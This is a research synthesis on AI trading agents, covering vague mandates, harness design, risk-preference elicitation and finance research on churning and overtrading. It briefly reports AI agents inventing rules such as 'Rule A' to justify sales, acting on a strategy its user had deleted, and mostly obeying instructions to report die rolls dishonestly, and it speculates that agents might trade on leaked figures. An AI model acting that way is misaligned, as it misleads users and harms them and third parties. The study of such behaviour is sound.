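The most direct evidence on vague instructions comes from the memecoin event. Some owners specified when to sell or changed particular settings, while others asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. Barton and colleagues reported in April that owners who gave specific instructions ended in profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked for performance.

The September paper repeats the figure but compares owners who wrote concrete, numeric instructions with "the median." The April version is more reliable because it compares two groups of owners, and a median account has no success rate of its own. It also defines a profit as ending the event with more than the owner had invested, after fees.

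Another 87 owners never used the chat feature and gave all their instructions through the settings and the strategy form. Of these, 41% made a profit, the highest share of any active group.

Both results fit the idea that gaps in a mandate cost money, but nobody randomly assigned owners to write good or bad instructions. Owners who think to specify an exit probably know more about trading, and they may also check on their agents more often or withdraw at a better time. Differences in behavior may also explain why owners who wrote mostly in Chinese were profitable more often than those who wrote mostly in English. Barton and colleagues could not tell whether that was the reason, or whether the Chinese-made model understood these owners better or their strategies were more specific.

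The 4.2 figure is also based on how many owners made a profit and leaves out how much they made or lost. An exit rule can greatly increase the share of accounts that make a profit without making their owners any richer as a group. Suppose an agent has no edge, sells whenever it is 10% ahead, and otherwise holds until it has lost 50%. If trading is free, it will end in profit five times out of six but break even on average.

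Still, the difference is large, and Barton and colleagues have a plausible explanation for part of it. Unlike an instruction to outperform, an instruction to sell at a certain price gives the agent something it can check each time it is called. They suggest that the platform should detect when a strategy has no exit rule or risk limit and prompt the owner to add one.

### Agents that held back

Loose instructions don't always lead to more trading. In testing for the memecoin event, once the fee sentence was at the top of the prompt, many agents saw promising price moves but didn't act on them, and 32.5% of their decisions to wait were mainly about the fee. The developers called this "fee paralysis." After they rewrote the passage to show the fee beside the coins' typical daily moves of 10% to 50%, the share of decisions to wait that were mainly about the fee fell below 10%.

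Whether this was a malfunction depends on what the owner wanted. The developers had to decide how readily agents should trade, and they chose more trading. They thought agents should invest promptly if the owner's strategy and settings justified it, and they measured success partly by how much of the money the agents had invested. But a purchase and a later sale cost 4.6% together, and the median account in the live event went on to lose half its money. Many owners would have been better off with the paralyzed agent.

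*STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) offers broader evidence of restraint. It gave 13 models $100,000 each in a simulation and had them trade 20 large American stocks once a day from March to June 2025. A portfolio of equal amounts of all 20 stocks, bought on the first day and held, had a maximum drawdown of 15.2%. Every model's maximum drawdown was smaller, ranging from 11.2% to 14.9%, and eight of the 13 models earned more than the portfolio's 0.4% return.

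Two of these models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1, also competed in Alpha Arena. GPT-5 gained 0.3% in StockBench, with a drawdown of 13.1%, but lost 63% in Alpha Arena. DeepSeek's drawdown was 14.1% in StockBench and about 48% in Alpha Arena. The comparison is rough because the markets and prompts differed. But StockBench also limited the harm an agent with a loose goal could do, because the models couldn't borrow or bet on falling prices and had only one chance a day to trade.

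The smaller drawdowns may not reflect good judgment. The models began with cash and could buy gradually, while the comparison portfolio was fully exposed from the first day, which came shortly before a sharp fall in April. In a separate run from January to April 2025, all the models did worse than buying and holding. StockBench also left out trading costs, so it couldn't penalize overtrading. (*Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* lists it among the few tests that include them, but Chen and colleagues state that theirs does not.)

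### Telling the causes apart

An agent may lose money because its mandate was vague, because its harness steered it badly, or because it had no edge. Any of these can produce the same loss, but clearer instructions would prevent only some losses.

There is strong evidence that the agents had no trading edge. In the memecoin event, they traded mainly with one another, so one agent's gain was largely another's loss. The average agent therefore had to lose roughly what it paid in fees, and no instruction could have changed that for the group as a whole. The agents on the second platform traded in an open market and would have lost money even without fees. Barton and colleagues tested about 77,000 candidate signals from that platform and found that they predicted winners no better than chance. The pattern extends beyond one company. Sina cites a comparison of eleven contests similar to Alpha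 Arena, in which the median model made money in only two.

Better models have not clearly solved this problem. In June 2026, DX Research Group replayed 416 real trading situations with three leading models, including Claude Fable 5, and measured how far each choice fell short of the best one available in hindsight. The average shortfall was between 2.63% and 2.64% for all three. The test covered seven days of short-term cryptocurrency trading, where it is especially hard to beat the market, and the result may not apply to slower strategies or to models with better information.

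An agent's instructions affect how much it loses even when it has no edge. If each trade uses the whole account and costs 0.1%, such an agent loses about 4% of its money over 45 trades and 63% over 1,000. A clear instruction to trade rarely would save most of that money, although it wouldn't make the agent any better at picking trades. Because loose instructions and the lack of an edge multiply each other's effects, it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the loss.

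The harness is the easiest cause to isolate because developers can change one part of it and keep everything else the same. The list of movers and the position of the fee sentence both had large effects. In other tests before the memecoin event, agents justified 57% of their sales with invented rules, such as "Rule A." The developers reduced this to 3% by removing law-like wording and stating that past decisions were not precedents. Agents also treated "allocate up to 33%" as a target, and some kept trading to get back to it. On the second platform, one agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its user had deleted, because the old text was still in its memory and the agent would have followed it even if the user's current instruction was clear.

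In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran five models in each of four harnesses, with one decision a day on two stocks and two cryptocurrencies, in August and September 2025. GPT-4.1 gained 41% on Tesla in one harness and lost 39% in another. In a harness that imitated a hedge fund, all five models lost 29.15% on Tesla. Qian and colleagues concluded that the harness matters more than the model.

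In the harness where GPT-4.1 lost 39% on Tesla, Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 22%, so the choice of model also mattered a great deal there. The test lasted only two months and didn't subtract fees. Still, it shows that choosing a well-known model determines only part of what a saver's agent will do.

There is much less evidence that isolates the effect of the mandate. The 4.2 figure comes from comparing people who also differed in other ways, and Season 1.5 gave each model only one account per version. The clearest sign that instructions left important choices open comes from the June replay, in which models faced the same situation three times without the option of staying out of the market. Claude Fable 5 changed which asset it chose, or whether it bet on a rise or a fall, in 35% of cases, and two Qwen models did so in 90% to 95%. Their strategies allowed more than one reasonable trade, and the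 changes made no measurable difference to the trades' results.

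## Can users say how much risk they want, and do models infer it?

Owners who gave specific instructions in the memecoin event did better than those who asked only for performance, which suggests that users should say what they want. That advice assumes that users can describe their attitude to risk and that the model will give that description the weight they intended. Recent experiments cast some doubt on both assumptions.

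### Describing a preference or showing it

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether people convey their attitude to risk better by describing it or by making choices. Their 267 American subjects each chose between two lotteries 13 times. A pair might offer $8 for certain or an 80% chance of $12. Each subject then wrote an instruction for an AI agent that would make similar choices for her, while her earlier choices were still on the screen. Finally, she made 13 new choices herself, without knowing that the researchers would use them to grade the agents. Her bonus could depend on an agent's choices as well as her own, so she had a reason to write a good instruction.

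For each subject, Ellis and Huang set up two agents using Claude Opus 4.5. One received her first 13 choices and the other only her instruction. They also tried several variations. The table shows how often each agent matched the subject's new choices.

| What the agent received | New choices matched | Out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the subject | 65% | 8.5 |
| Two of her easy choices | 68% | 8.8 |
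| Her written instruction | 71% | 9.2 |
| A description that Claude wrote from her choices | 73% | 9.5 |
| All 13 of her earlier choices | 74% | 9.6 |

The gap between choices and instructions is statistically reliable, but it amounts to less than half a choice in 13. More discouragingly, a written instruction improved the agent's record by less than one choice in 13 compared with knowing nothing about the subject (top row). Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, because people don't always choose the same way twice. A standard economic model fitted to the same 13 choices matched 75%, so the agent had probably learned most of what it could from those choices.

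Two choices were enough to work as well as a written instruction, provided they came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to expose inconsistent attitudes to risk. Easy pairs are less useful because nearly everyone answers them the same way.

The subjects' instructions seem to be weak because of how they were written. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the subjects' own, and referred much more often to expected value. The subjects tended to write about the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning. GPT-5.4's descriptions were worse than Claude's and did no better than the subjects' instructions. But when GPT-5.4 made its predictions from Claude's descriptions, it matched 74%.

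Some attitudes are also harder to describe than others. Suppose a subject prefers a certain $8 to an 80% chance of $12, but prefers a 20% chance of $12 to a 25% chance of $8. The second pair is the first with both chances cut to a quarter, so standard theory predicts that she will favor the same prize both times. Many people switch, and someone who is cautious when certainty is available and bold when it isn't would have trouble explaining that in a sentence. The two agents did about equally well for subjects who never switched. Each switch, out of a possible four, lowered the match by 4.1 percentage points for the agent with the instruction and 2.6 for the agent with the choices.

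The subjects were also poor judges of which method suited them. Ellis and Huang asked each subject to pick the agent that would decide for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the better agent, which is not reliably above chance.

Lotteries omit most of what makes a trading mandate difficult. The odds are shown, each choice is independent of the others, and the worst outcome is failing to win a few dollars. Participants don't have to decide how often to trade, watch an account fall for a month, or have a house deposit ready by spring. A mandate has to cover all of these, so written instructions might work less well for trading than they did for lotteries.

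Past choices can also mislead a trading agent because they include a person's mistakes. If she has traded too much or sold in a panic, an agent that imitates her will do the same. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when people's choices differ from what they say they want, it may be unclear which an agent should follow. When agents were given both written instructions and past choices, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time.

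### The skill of the writer

A person may know exactly what she wants and still write a poor instruction. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) isolated that problem by giving everyone the same goal. Participants wrote instructions for two AI agents, one to buy a used Toyota Camry and one to sell it. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could pay $22,000 elsewhere, so any two agents had $4,000 to divide, and neither gained anything without a deal. Participants earned more if their agents got more, and could test their instructions as often as they liked.

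The text of the instructions explained about 63% of the variation in participants' results, so the differences were not just randomness in the model's output. The writers' personal characteristics explained about 17%, although the agents knew nothing about the writers except what the instructions revealed. Using better models made little difference. When people negotiated the same deal themselves, their results varied about as much or slightly less, so delegating to AI did not reduce the differences between them. Imas and colleagues call the skill of instructing an agent "machine fluency."

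Users may also be wrong about which instructions work. Before a negotiation contest in February 2025, many participants assumed a ruthless agent would do best, but according to MIT Sloan, cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents spent a week buying and selling belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Here, however, instructions to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices or sales. The choice of model did affect prices. For the same item, Claude Opus 4.5 sold it for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did, compared with a median price of $12 across the market.

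The two results may be compatible. Anthropic built each agent's prompt from Claude's interview with the employee, which would have evened out differences in writing skill. It also compared employees only by how aggressively they wanted to bargain, while Imas and colleagues measured the effect of the whole text. Either way, users are unlikely to notice how well an agent serves them. Employees rated Haiku's deals almost exactly as fair as Opus's.

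The saver has a harder task than either group. Both sets of agents were bargaining over a price, and a participant in the car experiment could find out within minutes whether a new instruction worked better. A saver who wrote a better mandate would need months or years to distinguish its effect from market luck.

### When a vague goal is convenient

People may also leave an instruction vague because they would rather not spell out what they want. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants rolled a die in private ten times and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could make more money by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine report them and gave it instructions in one of three ways.

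| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each of the six possible rolls | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A participant who gives the machine rules has to write something like "if the die shows 2, report 6" to cheat, while one who uses the dial only has to turn it towards profit. Köbis and colleagues argue that the dial makes cheating feel less wrong, because the participant profits from a lie that she neither told nor explicitly ordered. In a second study, people could choose whether to use the machine, and the percentages were nearly the same among those who used it.

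The 15% figure probably makes the dial look worse than it was, because only one of the seven settings counted as honest. Moving the dial a single notch towards profit counted as partial cheating. Instructions in ordinary language, which are closer to a trading mandate, led to much less cheating than the dial did. About 25% of the participants who wrote such instructions said they had asked for dishonest reports, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. Independent raters put the figure for ordinary-language instructions at 40%. A trading user can still write "maximise profit," though, which is the last setting on the dial.

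When instructed to cheat fully, about half of the human agents refused, even though they were paid to comply, while the AI agents overwhelmingly obeyed. The AI agents ran on GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and newer models may refuse more often. Explicit prohibitions reduced the cheating but usually didn't eliminate it.

A broad goal therefore lets users benefit from conduct they wouldn't order outright. A user who would never tell an agent to trade on leaked earnings figures could still profit if it did so on its own. This explains misconduct towards other people better than it explains overtrading or excess risk, where the user bears most of the losses. It might play some part there too, because someone who would be embarrassed to write "borrow five times my savings and buy memecoins" can write "be aggressive" and blame the agent if the money is lost.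 This is a guess, since none of these experiments put people's own savings at risk. If it is right, teaching users to write better instructions won't help those who prefer to stay vague.

### The investor a model imagines

When a user doesn't state a risk tolerance, the model has to assume one. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 to imagine being an individual investor and answer a questionnaire from the broker Charles Schwab, 100 times each. GPT-4o's answers were rated moderately aggressive, and the other two models' answers moderate. In 293 of the 300 runs, the model described an investor who would not withdraw the money for more than five years. A trading agent that made the same assumption would be badly wrong about a user who needs the money within a few months.

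These models readily changed their answers when Cho and colleagues gave them a single fact about the investor. GPT-4o's average risk score fell from 30 for an investor in her twenties to 20 for one in her fifties, and from 30 for someone of above-average wealth to 13 for someone of below-average wealth. But the models sometimes drew different conclusions from the same word. GPT-4o assumed a longer investment horizon when playing a "risk-seeking" person than when playing a "risk-averse" one, while Gemini assumed a much shorter one. So two users who both say they like risk could get agents that make opposite assumptions about when they will need the money.

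The models in the previous test played investors rather than acting for one. *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov et al., 2025) tested six models of about the same age on decisions made for a user. She could get a partial refund for waiting longer for an appointment, and the prompt didn't say how much she minded waiting. Gemini 2.0 Flash would make her wait an extra hour for €0.20, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet required about €11. Rewriting the request as if it came directly from the user cut GPT-4o's price from €5.32 to €2.49 and raised Gemini's to €1.19. The models were putting their own price on her time, and that price changed with the wording. An agent makes the same kind of judgment, with much more money at stake, when it has to decide how large a drawdown is worth accepting for a higher return.

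### Willingness and capacity

The question "how much risk do you want?" combines two things that financial advisers treat separately. *Willingness* is how much risk a person is prepared to take, given her temperament and aims. *Capacity* is how much she can afford to lose, given her savings, her income and when she needs the money. A wealthy retiree who can't sleep after a 5% fall has the capacity for risk but not the willingness. The saver with the house deposit may be willing to risk more than she can afford to lose.

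Suppose an investor enjoys risk but must have at least $9,000 of her $10,000 in six months. If stocks have a volatility of 20% a year, their standard deviation over six months is about 14%. Ignoring any expected gain and assuming normally distributed returns, she has about one chance in four of ending up with less than $9,000 if the whole account is in stocks. To reduce that chance to one in twenty, she would have to hold no more than about 43% in stocks. Another person with the same temperament, a steady salary and no need for the money for 20 years could reasonably hold 100%. In both cases, the sensible limit is the lower of the risk the person is willing to take and the risk she can afford to take.

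Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, found that models' recommendations depend far more on clients' willingness to take risk than on their ability to take it. They had GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4 divide the money of 1,000 invented clients among 20 investment products. Then they fitted statistical models to predict the recommendations from the clients' details, and measured how much each detail contributed. For the share in stocks, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 88% of the predictive weight with GPT-4o and 55% with the full-sized GPT-5.4. Income contributed very little, and age and investment horizon came a distant second to risk tolerance for most of the AI models. Requiring GPT-5.4 to search the web first lowered the weight of risk tolerance only to 51%.

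Weighting risk tolerance heavily isn't necessarily a mistake. In the standard model of risk aversion, the investor's age and horizon don't affect the best share of stocks. But that model leaves out salaries and bills, which determine capacity for risk. Ross and Lo also point out that stated tolerance doesn't reliably measure even willingness to take risk, because investors tend to overstate their tolerance when markets are rising and understate it after losses. A saver who sets up her agent during a boom could get a riskier portfolio than she would choose a year later.

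Models gave better advice when the requests were more realistic. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for help with spending and investing, then simulated people following GPT-5.2's advice throughout their lives. The recommended share of stocks fell with age after 45. Nearly all the simulated people had a savings buffer of more than $10,000 by age 30, and they put the risky part of their money mostly into diversified funds, with little in single stocks or cryptocurrency. Gemini 3 Flash and the more recent GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar advice.

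The difference may arise because Ross and Lo's profiles always stated a risk tolerance. People who write their own requests may leave it out, and the model then has to rely on clues such as age, as the models did in the questionnaire experiment. If that is the reason, a user who adds "I'm comfortable with risk" to her mandate could lead the agent to give less weight to the facts that limit how much she can afford to lose.

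Models can also draw conclusions that the user never intended. GPT-5.2 recommended a higher share in diversified stock funds to men than to women. To find out why, Choukhmane and colleagues randomly added a label such as "I am a man" to requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender. About two-thirds of the gap came from differences in what men and women had written, and the other third came from the label alone.

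All of these people asked for advice about their finances as a whole, which prompts a model to consider age, income and savings. An instruction to trade on signals does little to prompt this. But users can describe their capacity for risk more easily than their tolerance for it. A user may struggle to say how she feels about a 20% loss, but she knows when her house deposit is due and how much it has to be. If models use such facts as readily as they seemed to with the teachers' pensions, stating the date and amount might help her more than carefully describing her temperament.

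## What does finance know about delegates who trade too much?

Some human brokers and fund managers have traded far more than was good for their clients. A broker may want commissions, a fund manager may want to look busy, and a manager who has fallen behind may want one big win. A language model has none of these motives in the ordinary sense, so these explanations don't automatically apply to an AI agent.

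### Brokers who earn by the trade

A broker who collects a commission on each trade earns more by trading a client's account more often, whether or not the client gains. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, describes a customer called Laura whose account lost more than $9,000 in under a year while her broker made more than $11,000 in commissions. If the loss includes those commissions, the trades made a little money before commissions were deducted.

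Because motives are hard to see, regulators look for churning in the trading record, mainly with two ratios. These are turnover and the cost-to-equity ratio, which divides a year's trading costs by the average value of the account to give the return the account needs to break even. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 18-13*, a turnover of 6 or a cost ratio above 20% generally indicates excessive trading. No single test is decisive, and lower figures have been enough in some cases. Regulators also look for in-and-out trading, in which a broker buys a stock and sells it again within days.

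Suppose a client's account averages $50,000 over a year. Her broker buys $300,000 of securities for it and charges $12,000 in commissions and other costs. The turnover is 300,000/50,000, or 6. The cost ratio is 12,000/50,000, or 24%, so her investments have to gain 24% for her to break even.

Real cases can be much worse. ThinkAdvisor's *Rep Churned Senior Business Owner's Account, Violated Reg BI* (2024) describes a broker who had a customer buy nearly $82,000 of a semiconductor stock and sell it at a loss the same day, which generated $2,000 in commissions. He recommended only 58 transactions in two and a half years, but they cost the customer $96,496. In another case, FINRA (2021) found that costs made it virtually impossible for a broker's customers to profit. The table compares these accounts with the ten AI models that traded Chinese stocks in Zhu and colleagues' simulation.

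| Account | Turnover per year | Costs per year, as a share of the account |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 6 | 24% |
| Customer in the 2024 case | 23 | 104% |
| Customers in the 2021 case | 16 to 33 | 69% to 176% |
| Ten AI models in a simulation | 14 to 101 | about 1% to 20% |

All ten models exceeded the turnover threshold, but at most one, the busiest, came close to the cost threshold. The two tests agree only when trading is expensive. A turnover of 6 costs 20% of the account if a round trip (buying a stock and later selling it) costs 3.3% of the purchase price. The client in the worked example pays 4% per round trip, and the customer in the 2024 case paid about 4.5%. In the earlier example of an agent with 1,000 signals, a round trip costs 0.1%, so turnover has to reach 200 before costs take 20% of the account. In the memecoin event, a round trip cost 4.6%, so a turnover of less than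 5 was enough.

The cost ratio is therefore the better test for an AI agent, provided it includes everything the user pays, such as data subscriptions and model fees.

American regulators still use both thresholds, although the rule behind them has changed. Since June 2020, brokers who recommend trades to ordinary customers have had to follow the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Regulation Best Interest. FINRA (2020) filed an amendment so that its older suitability rule no longer applies to recommendations the new regulation covers. The same filing removed a requirement to show that the broker controlled the account. Financial Advisor's *Finra Backs Reg BI As It Fines And Suspends A Broker* reports that FINRA looks at the same turnover and cost figures when it enforces the new regulation.

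FINRA's first case under the regulation involved a 63-year-old with a liquid net worth of about $50,000. According to Ascensus' *FINRA Issues First Reg BI Enforcement Action*, his broker recommended more than 350 trades between July 2020 and November 2021. The trades cost him over $54,000, while his account averaged less than $30,000.

The end of the control requirement matters for AI agents that ask before each order. A customer may approve every trade and still end up with far too many, because each request covers one trade and the harm comes from the total. But the regulation applies to brokers' recommendations, so it may not cover trades that a customer's own outside agent chooses.

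The model earns no commission, so it lacks a broker's motive for churning, although the companies around it may profit from its trading. Excessive trading still harms the account. Both ratios measure what happened to the account, so a user could calculate them for her own agent without knowing why it traded.

### Managers who need to look busy

A fund manager who earns no commissions may still trade for no good reason. In *Noise Trading, Delegated Portfolio Management, and Economic Welfare*, Dow and Gorton (1997) noted that turnover on the New York Stock Exchange had reached 48% in 1992, which seemed hard to explain by the usual rational motives for trading. They suggested that the contract between managers and clients was part of the reason.

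A good manager will often find it best to keep the existing portfolio. Dow and Gorton call this "actively doing nothing," and a client can't distinguish it from "simply doing nothing." Suppose that a manager who searches for good trades has an even chance of finding one each month, and that each one earns the client $1,000. In months when he finds none, he should leave her portfolio alone.

If she paid him $100 for every month without a loss, he could collect the money without searching for good trades. So she pays him only for months that show a profit. He then earns nothing in a month without a good trade, unless he gambles. Suppose he places a bet that costs $50 to make and is equally likely to gain or lose $1,000. The bet gives him an even chance of the bonus, but it costs her $100 on average, $50 in trading costs and $50 in undeserved bonuses.

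A fine of more than $100 for each losing month would stop him. But Dow and Gorton assume limited liability, so the client can't fine the manager for decisions that turn out badly. She puts up with the gambling because she keeps $900 in the good months and loses an average of $100 in the others, which still leaves her $400 a month ahead. He keeps searching as long as he would accept less than $25 a month for the effort, because searching raises his chance of a bonus from 50% to 75%.

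Dow and Gorton show that the best contract a client can write may induce this kind of trading, even when everyone is rational. They also show that it need not harm the market. The managers lose money to people who trade to hedge other risks. Those people then trade more, which lets well-informed managers invest larger sums at a profit. In some cases everyone is better off, including the clients who pay for the pointless trades.

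Only 1.7% of American mutual funds charged performance fees in 1999, though, according to Dasgupta and Prat (2006), in *Financial equilibrium with career concerns*. The rest earned a fee on the money they managed, so their income depended on keeping investors. Dasgupta and Prat show that concern for reputation alone can produce the same useless trading.

In their basic model, an asset is equally likely to turn out to be worth 0 or 1. Good managers know which, and bad managers don't. A manager can buy, sell or stay out. Dealers charge more than 0.5 for the asset and pay less than 0.5 for it, because the manager may know its value. A bad manager who buys at 0.55, for instance, loses 0.05 on average, so he would stay out if he had no reputation to protect.

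The investor sees the result and decides whether to keep the manager for another period. If he didn't trade, she concludes that he had no information and replaces him. If he traded at random, he was right half the time, and she can't tell a lucky guess from knowledge. An uninformed manager therefore trades in the first period. In the second, he no longer needs to impress her, so he stops.

This makes an average return as damaging to a manager as a loss, since both suggest he knew nothing. The extra trading is greatest when very few managers have information. Dasgupta and Prat relaxed several assumptions and found that the result needs only one mild condition: good managers must be more likely than bad ones to receive useful information. An equilibrium without the useless trading would require investors to punish managers for high returns.

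A language model doesn't risk its job by answering "hold", so neither argument applies directly to its decisions. But the people who choose and design agents could still push it to trade. A user whose agent has done nothing for a month may not know whether it is waiting for a good trade, unable to find one, or broken. If enough users switch to agents that trade more, companies will have a reason to offer them. The run in which GPT-5.4 bet pennies for the rest of a football season was sensible if the model had no edge, but a paying customer might well have replaced it.

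The user has some advantages over Dow and Gorton's client, however. Dow and Gorton write that designing a manager's contract is largely a matter of making it easier to tell a manager who decided not to trade from one who did no work. A harness can record every call, the data the model received and the reason it gave for waiting. The stated reason may not be the real one, but the record at least shows that the agent was running and had price data.

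Approving of inactivity in a model is also safer than paying a human for it. The human may stop searching and enjoy the free time, but a model doesn't benefit from free time. Approval still has a drawback, since the coding agents with explicit permission to do nothing were also more likely to leave faulty code alone. But the saver can tell her agent that "hold" is a good answer without creating a contract that attracts people who want to be paid for doing nothing.

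### Managers who have fallen behind

The manager who bets on a coin toss trades needlessly and also takes risk. Fund managers face a similar temptation when their pay depends on their rank. *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, from strategy+business, explains that a manager might receive a bonus equal to her whole salary for finishing in the top quarter of similar funds, half as much for the next quarter, and nothing below the median. Her company's income also rises more after good results than it falls after bad ones, because the company earns a percentage of the money it manages, and investors put a lot of money into winning funds but take little out of losing ones.

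Suppose a manager is five percentage points behind the leader at midyear and gets a bonus only if she catches up. If the difference between their returns for the rest of the year is normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of five points, she has a 16% chance. Tripling the standard deviation raises her chance to 37%. Her clients then face three times the risk for the same average return, while she loses nothing by falling further behind, because she gets no bonus either way.

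Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, studied 334 growth funds between 1976 and 1991. They treated each year as a tournament and compared the volatility of each fund's returns before and after midyear. Funds that were behind at midyear tended to raise their volatility more than funds that were ahead. The effect was stronger in the later years, as investors and the press paid more attention to rankings.

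Chevalier and Ellison (1997), in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, had more direct evidence because they looked at what the funds held. They first estimated how new investment depended on past returns for growth funds and growth-and-income funds from 1982 to 1992. From this, they could tell which funds stood to gain from more risk and which from less, given their results so far that year. They then compared holdings in September and December and found that funds changed their risk in the direction that would attract more money.

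Later studies disagree about how well the tournament result holds up. *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Busse, 2001) found that the pattern disappears when volatility is calculated from daily returns instead of monthly ones. Each day's return is related to the previous day's, which biases the monthly estimates. *Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Schwarz, 2012) found that ranking funds by their midyear returns also sorts them by how much risk they took in the first half. This creates another bias, because unusually high or low risk tends to return to normal, which can look like a deliberate change. After correcting for this, the paper still found that funds with poor first halves increased their risk.

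The behavior may also have faded. *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* reports that poorly performing funds took more risk towards the end of the year before 2000 but not afterwards. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2024) used daily data from 1999 to 2022 and found that, relative to funds in the middle, leading funds reduced their yearly volatility by 0.42 percentage points and trailing funds reduced theirs by 0.34 points. The gap between leading and trailing funds is in the direction that Brown and colleagues found, but it is very small, and it comes from leading funds protecting their position rather than trailing funds taking more risk.

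Chen, Hughson and Stoughton suggest that trailing managers may fear losing their jobs. Their theory leaves this fear out. It predicts that with three or more competitors, everyone takes as much risk as possible from the start, and the leader later cuts back only if her lead is large enough. The funds with the largest leads did cut their risk the most.

Clients seem to have been worse off when fund managers took extra risk. Huang, Sialm and Zhang, in *Risk Shifting and Mutual Fund Performance*, found that funds that increased their risk performed worse than funds that kept it stable. If managers had been responding to better opportunities, we would expect the funds that increased their risk to have performed better.

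An AI agent's instructions can encourage risk in the same way as a manager's bonus. If the goal is "Double the money by June" or "finish first," losing 10% of the account and losing 90% are equal failures. An agent that takes either goal literally has the same reason to gamble as the manager who is five points behind. Fear of losing their jobs may hold human managers back, but an agent has no job to lose, so it lacks that restraint unless its mandate supplies a substitute, such as a maximum loss.

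There is some evidence that models behave this way, but it comes from the gambling experiments, not from markets. The models took more risk after a loss or when they had to set themselves a target. On present evidence, the worry about AI agents that fall behind is based more on the wording of their goals than on anything known about fund managers.

### Investors who do it to themselves

All of these explanations involve a delegate whose rewards differ from the client's. But conflicting interests can't be the whole explanation, because people also overtrade with their own money. Barber and Odean (2000) found this in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, a study of 66,465 households with accounts at a large American discount broker from 1991 to 1996.

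| Investor | Return per year | $10,000 after six years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| The market | 17.9% | $26,900 |
| Average household | 16.4% | $24,900 |
| Households that traded most | 11.4% | $19,100 |

Even in those exceptionally good years, the market's return was below the 20% cost ratio that regulators treat as a sign of churning. The average household replaced about 75% of its portfolio each year. It also preferred small companies, cheap-looking "value" stocks and stocks that swing more than the market, so its return reflects more than the cost of trading. The difference in return between the most active households and the average one, five percentage points a year, is a better measure of that cost.

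Barber and Odean argue that overconfidence can explain the heavy trading. An investor who thinks her information is better than it is will expect to profit from trades that don't cover their costs. Other economists, including Bonaparte and Cooper (2010) in *Rationalizing Trading Frequency and Returns*, have looked for explanations in which frequent traders behave rationally. The households chose how often to trade, and those who traded a lot may differ in other ways. Trading is also much cheaper now, so the same number of trades would cost investors less today.

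These households traded too much even though nobody paid them to and they bore the losses themselves. Overtrading therefore doesn't require a conflict of interest, so an AI agent could overtrade even if it has nothing to gain from a trade.

Overconfidence also applies to AI systems more easily than the other explanations do, because it requires only that a trader overestimate its own edge, not that it want money or reputation. The models that Zhu and colleagues tested estimated their own chances poorly, and even the least active one had about nineteen times the turnover of the average household in Barber and Odean's data, though the market and the trading costs were different.

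Delegation may not help an overconfident owner much, because a person who would trade too often herself can instruct her delegate to do the same. The users who set their momentum agents to the maximum frequency on DX Research Group's platform may have done this.

### An order to sell at 9% of volume

An automated order can do damage if its instructions leave out something important, even when overconfidence plays no part. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes, an event known as the flash crash. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the SEC released the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, that September.

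According to the report, markets were already unusually volatile and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (S&P 500 futures worth about $4.1 billion) to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time.

The rule is precise, and it makes sense in a calm market. Heavy volume usually means that many buyers are present, so a large order can go through faster without pushing the price down. But volume can also rise because traders are reselling the same contracts to one another, as the report describes high-speed traders doing while the price fell. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program's target for the next minute is about 900. If volume jumps to 50,000, the target rises to about 4,500, even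 if no new buyer has arrived.

A human trader with the same order would probably have slowed down when the price collapsed, since the company presumably wanted a reasonable price as well as a quick sale. The program's instructions did not include the goal of a reasonable price. A minimum price or a minimum duration would have added it.

How much of the crash this order caused is disputed. The day after the report came out, CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the contracts trade, pointed out that the order was 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 5% of sales during the three and a half minutes when prices fell fastest. The whole order took about twenty minutes, and the program sold more than half of it while prices were rising again.

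CME Group had an interest in defending its market and its customer, but it is important that the program sold some of its contracts during the recovery, because those sales can't have caused the fall before it. The 5% figure is less persuasive, because the program's earlier sales could have used up the available buyers, so that later sales by other people had a much larger effect. A program that bases its sales on the previous minute's volume will also fall below its 9% target whenever volume is growing quickly, as it does in a panic.

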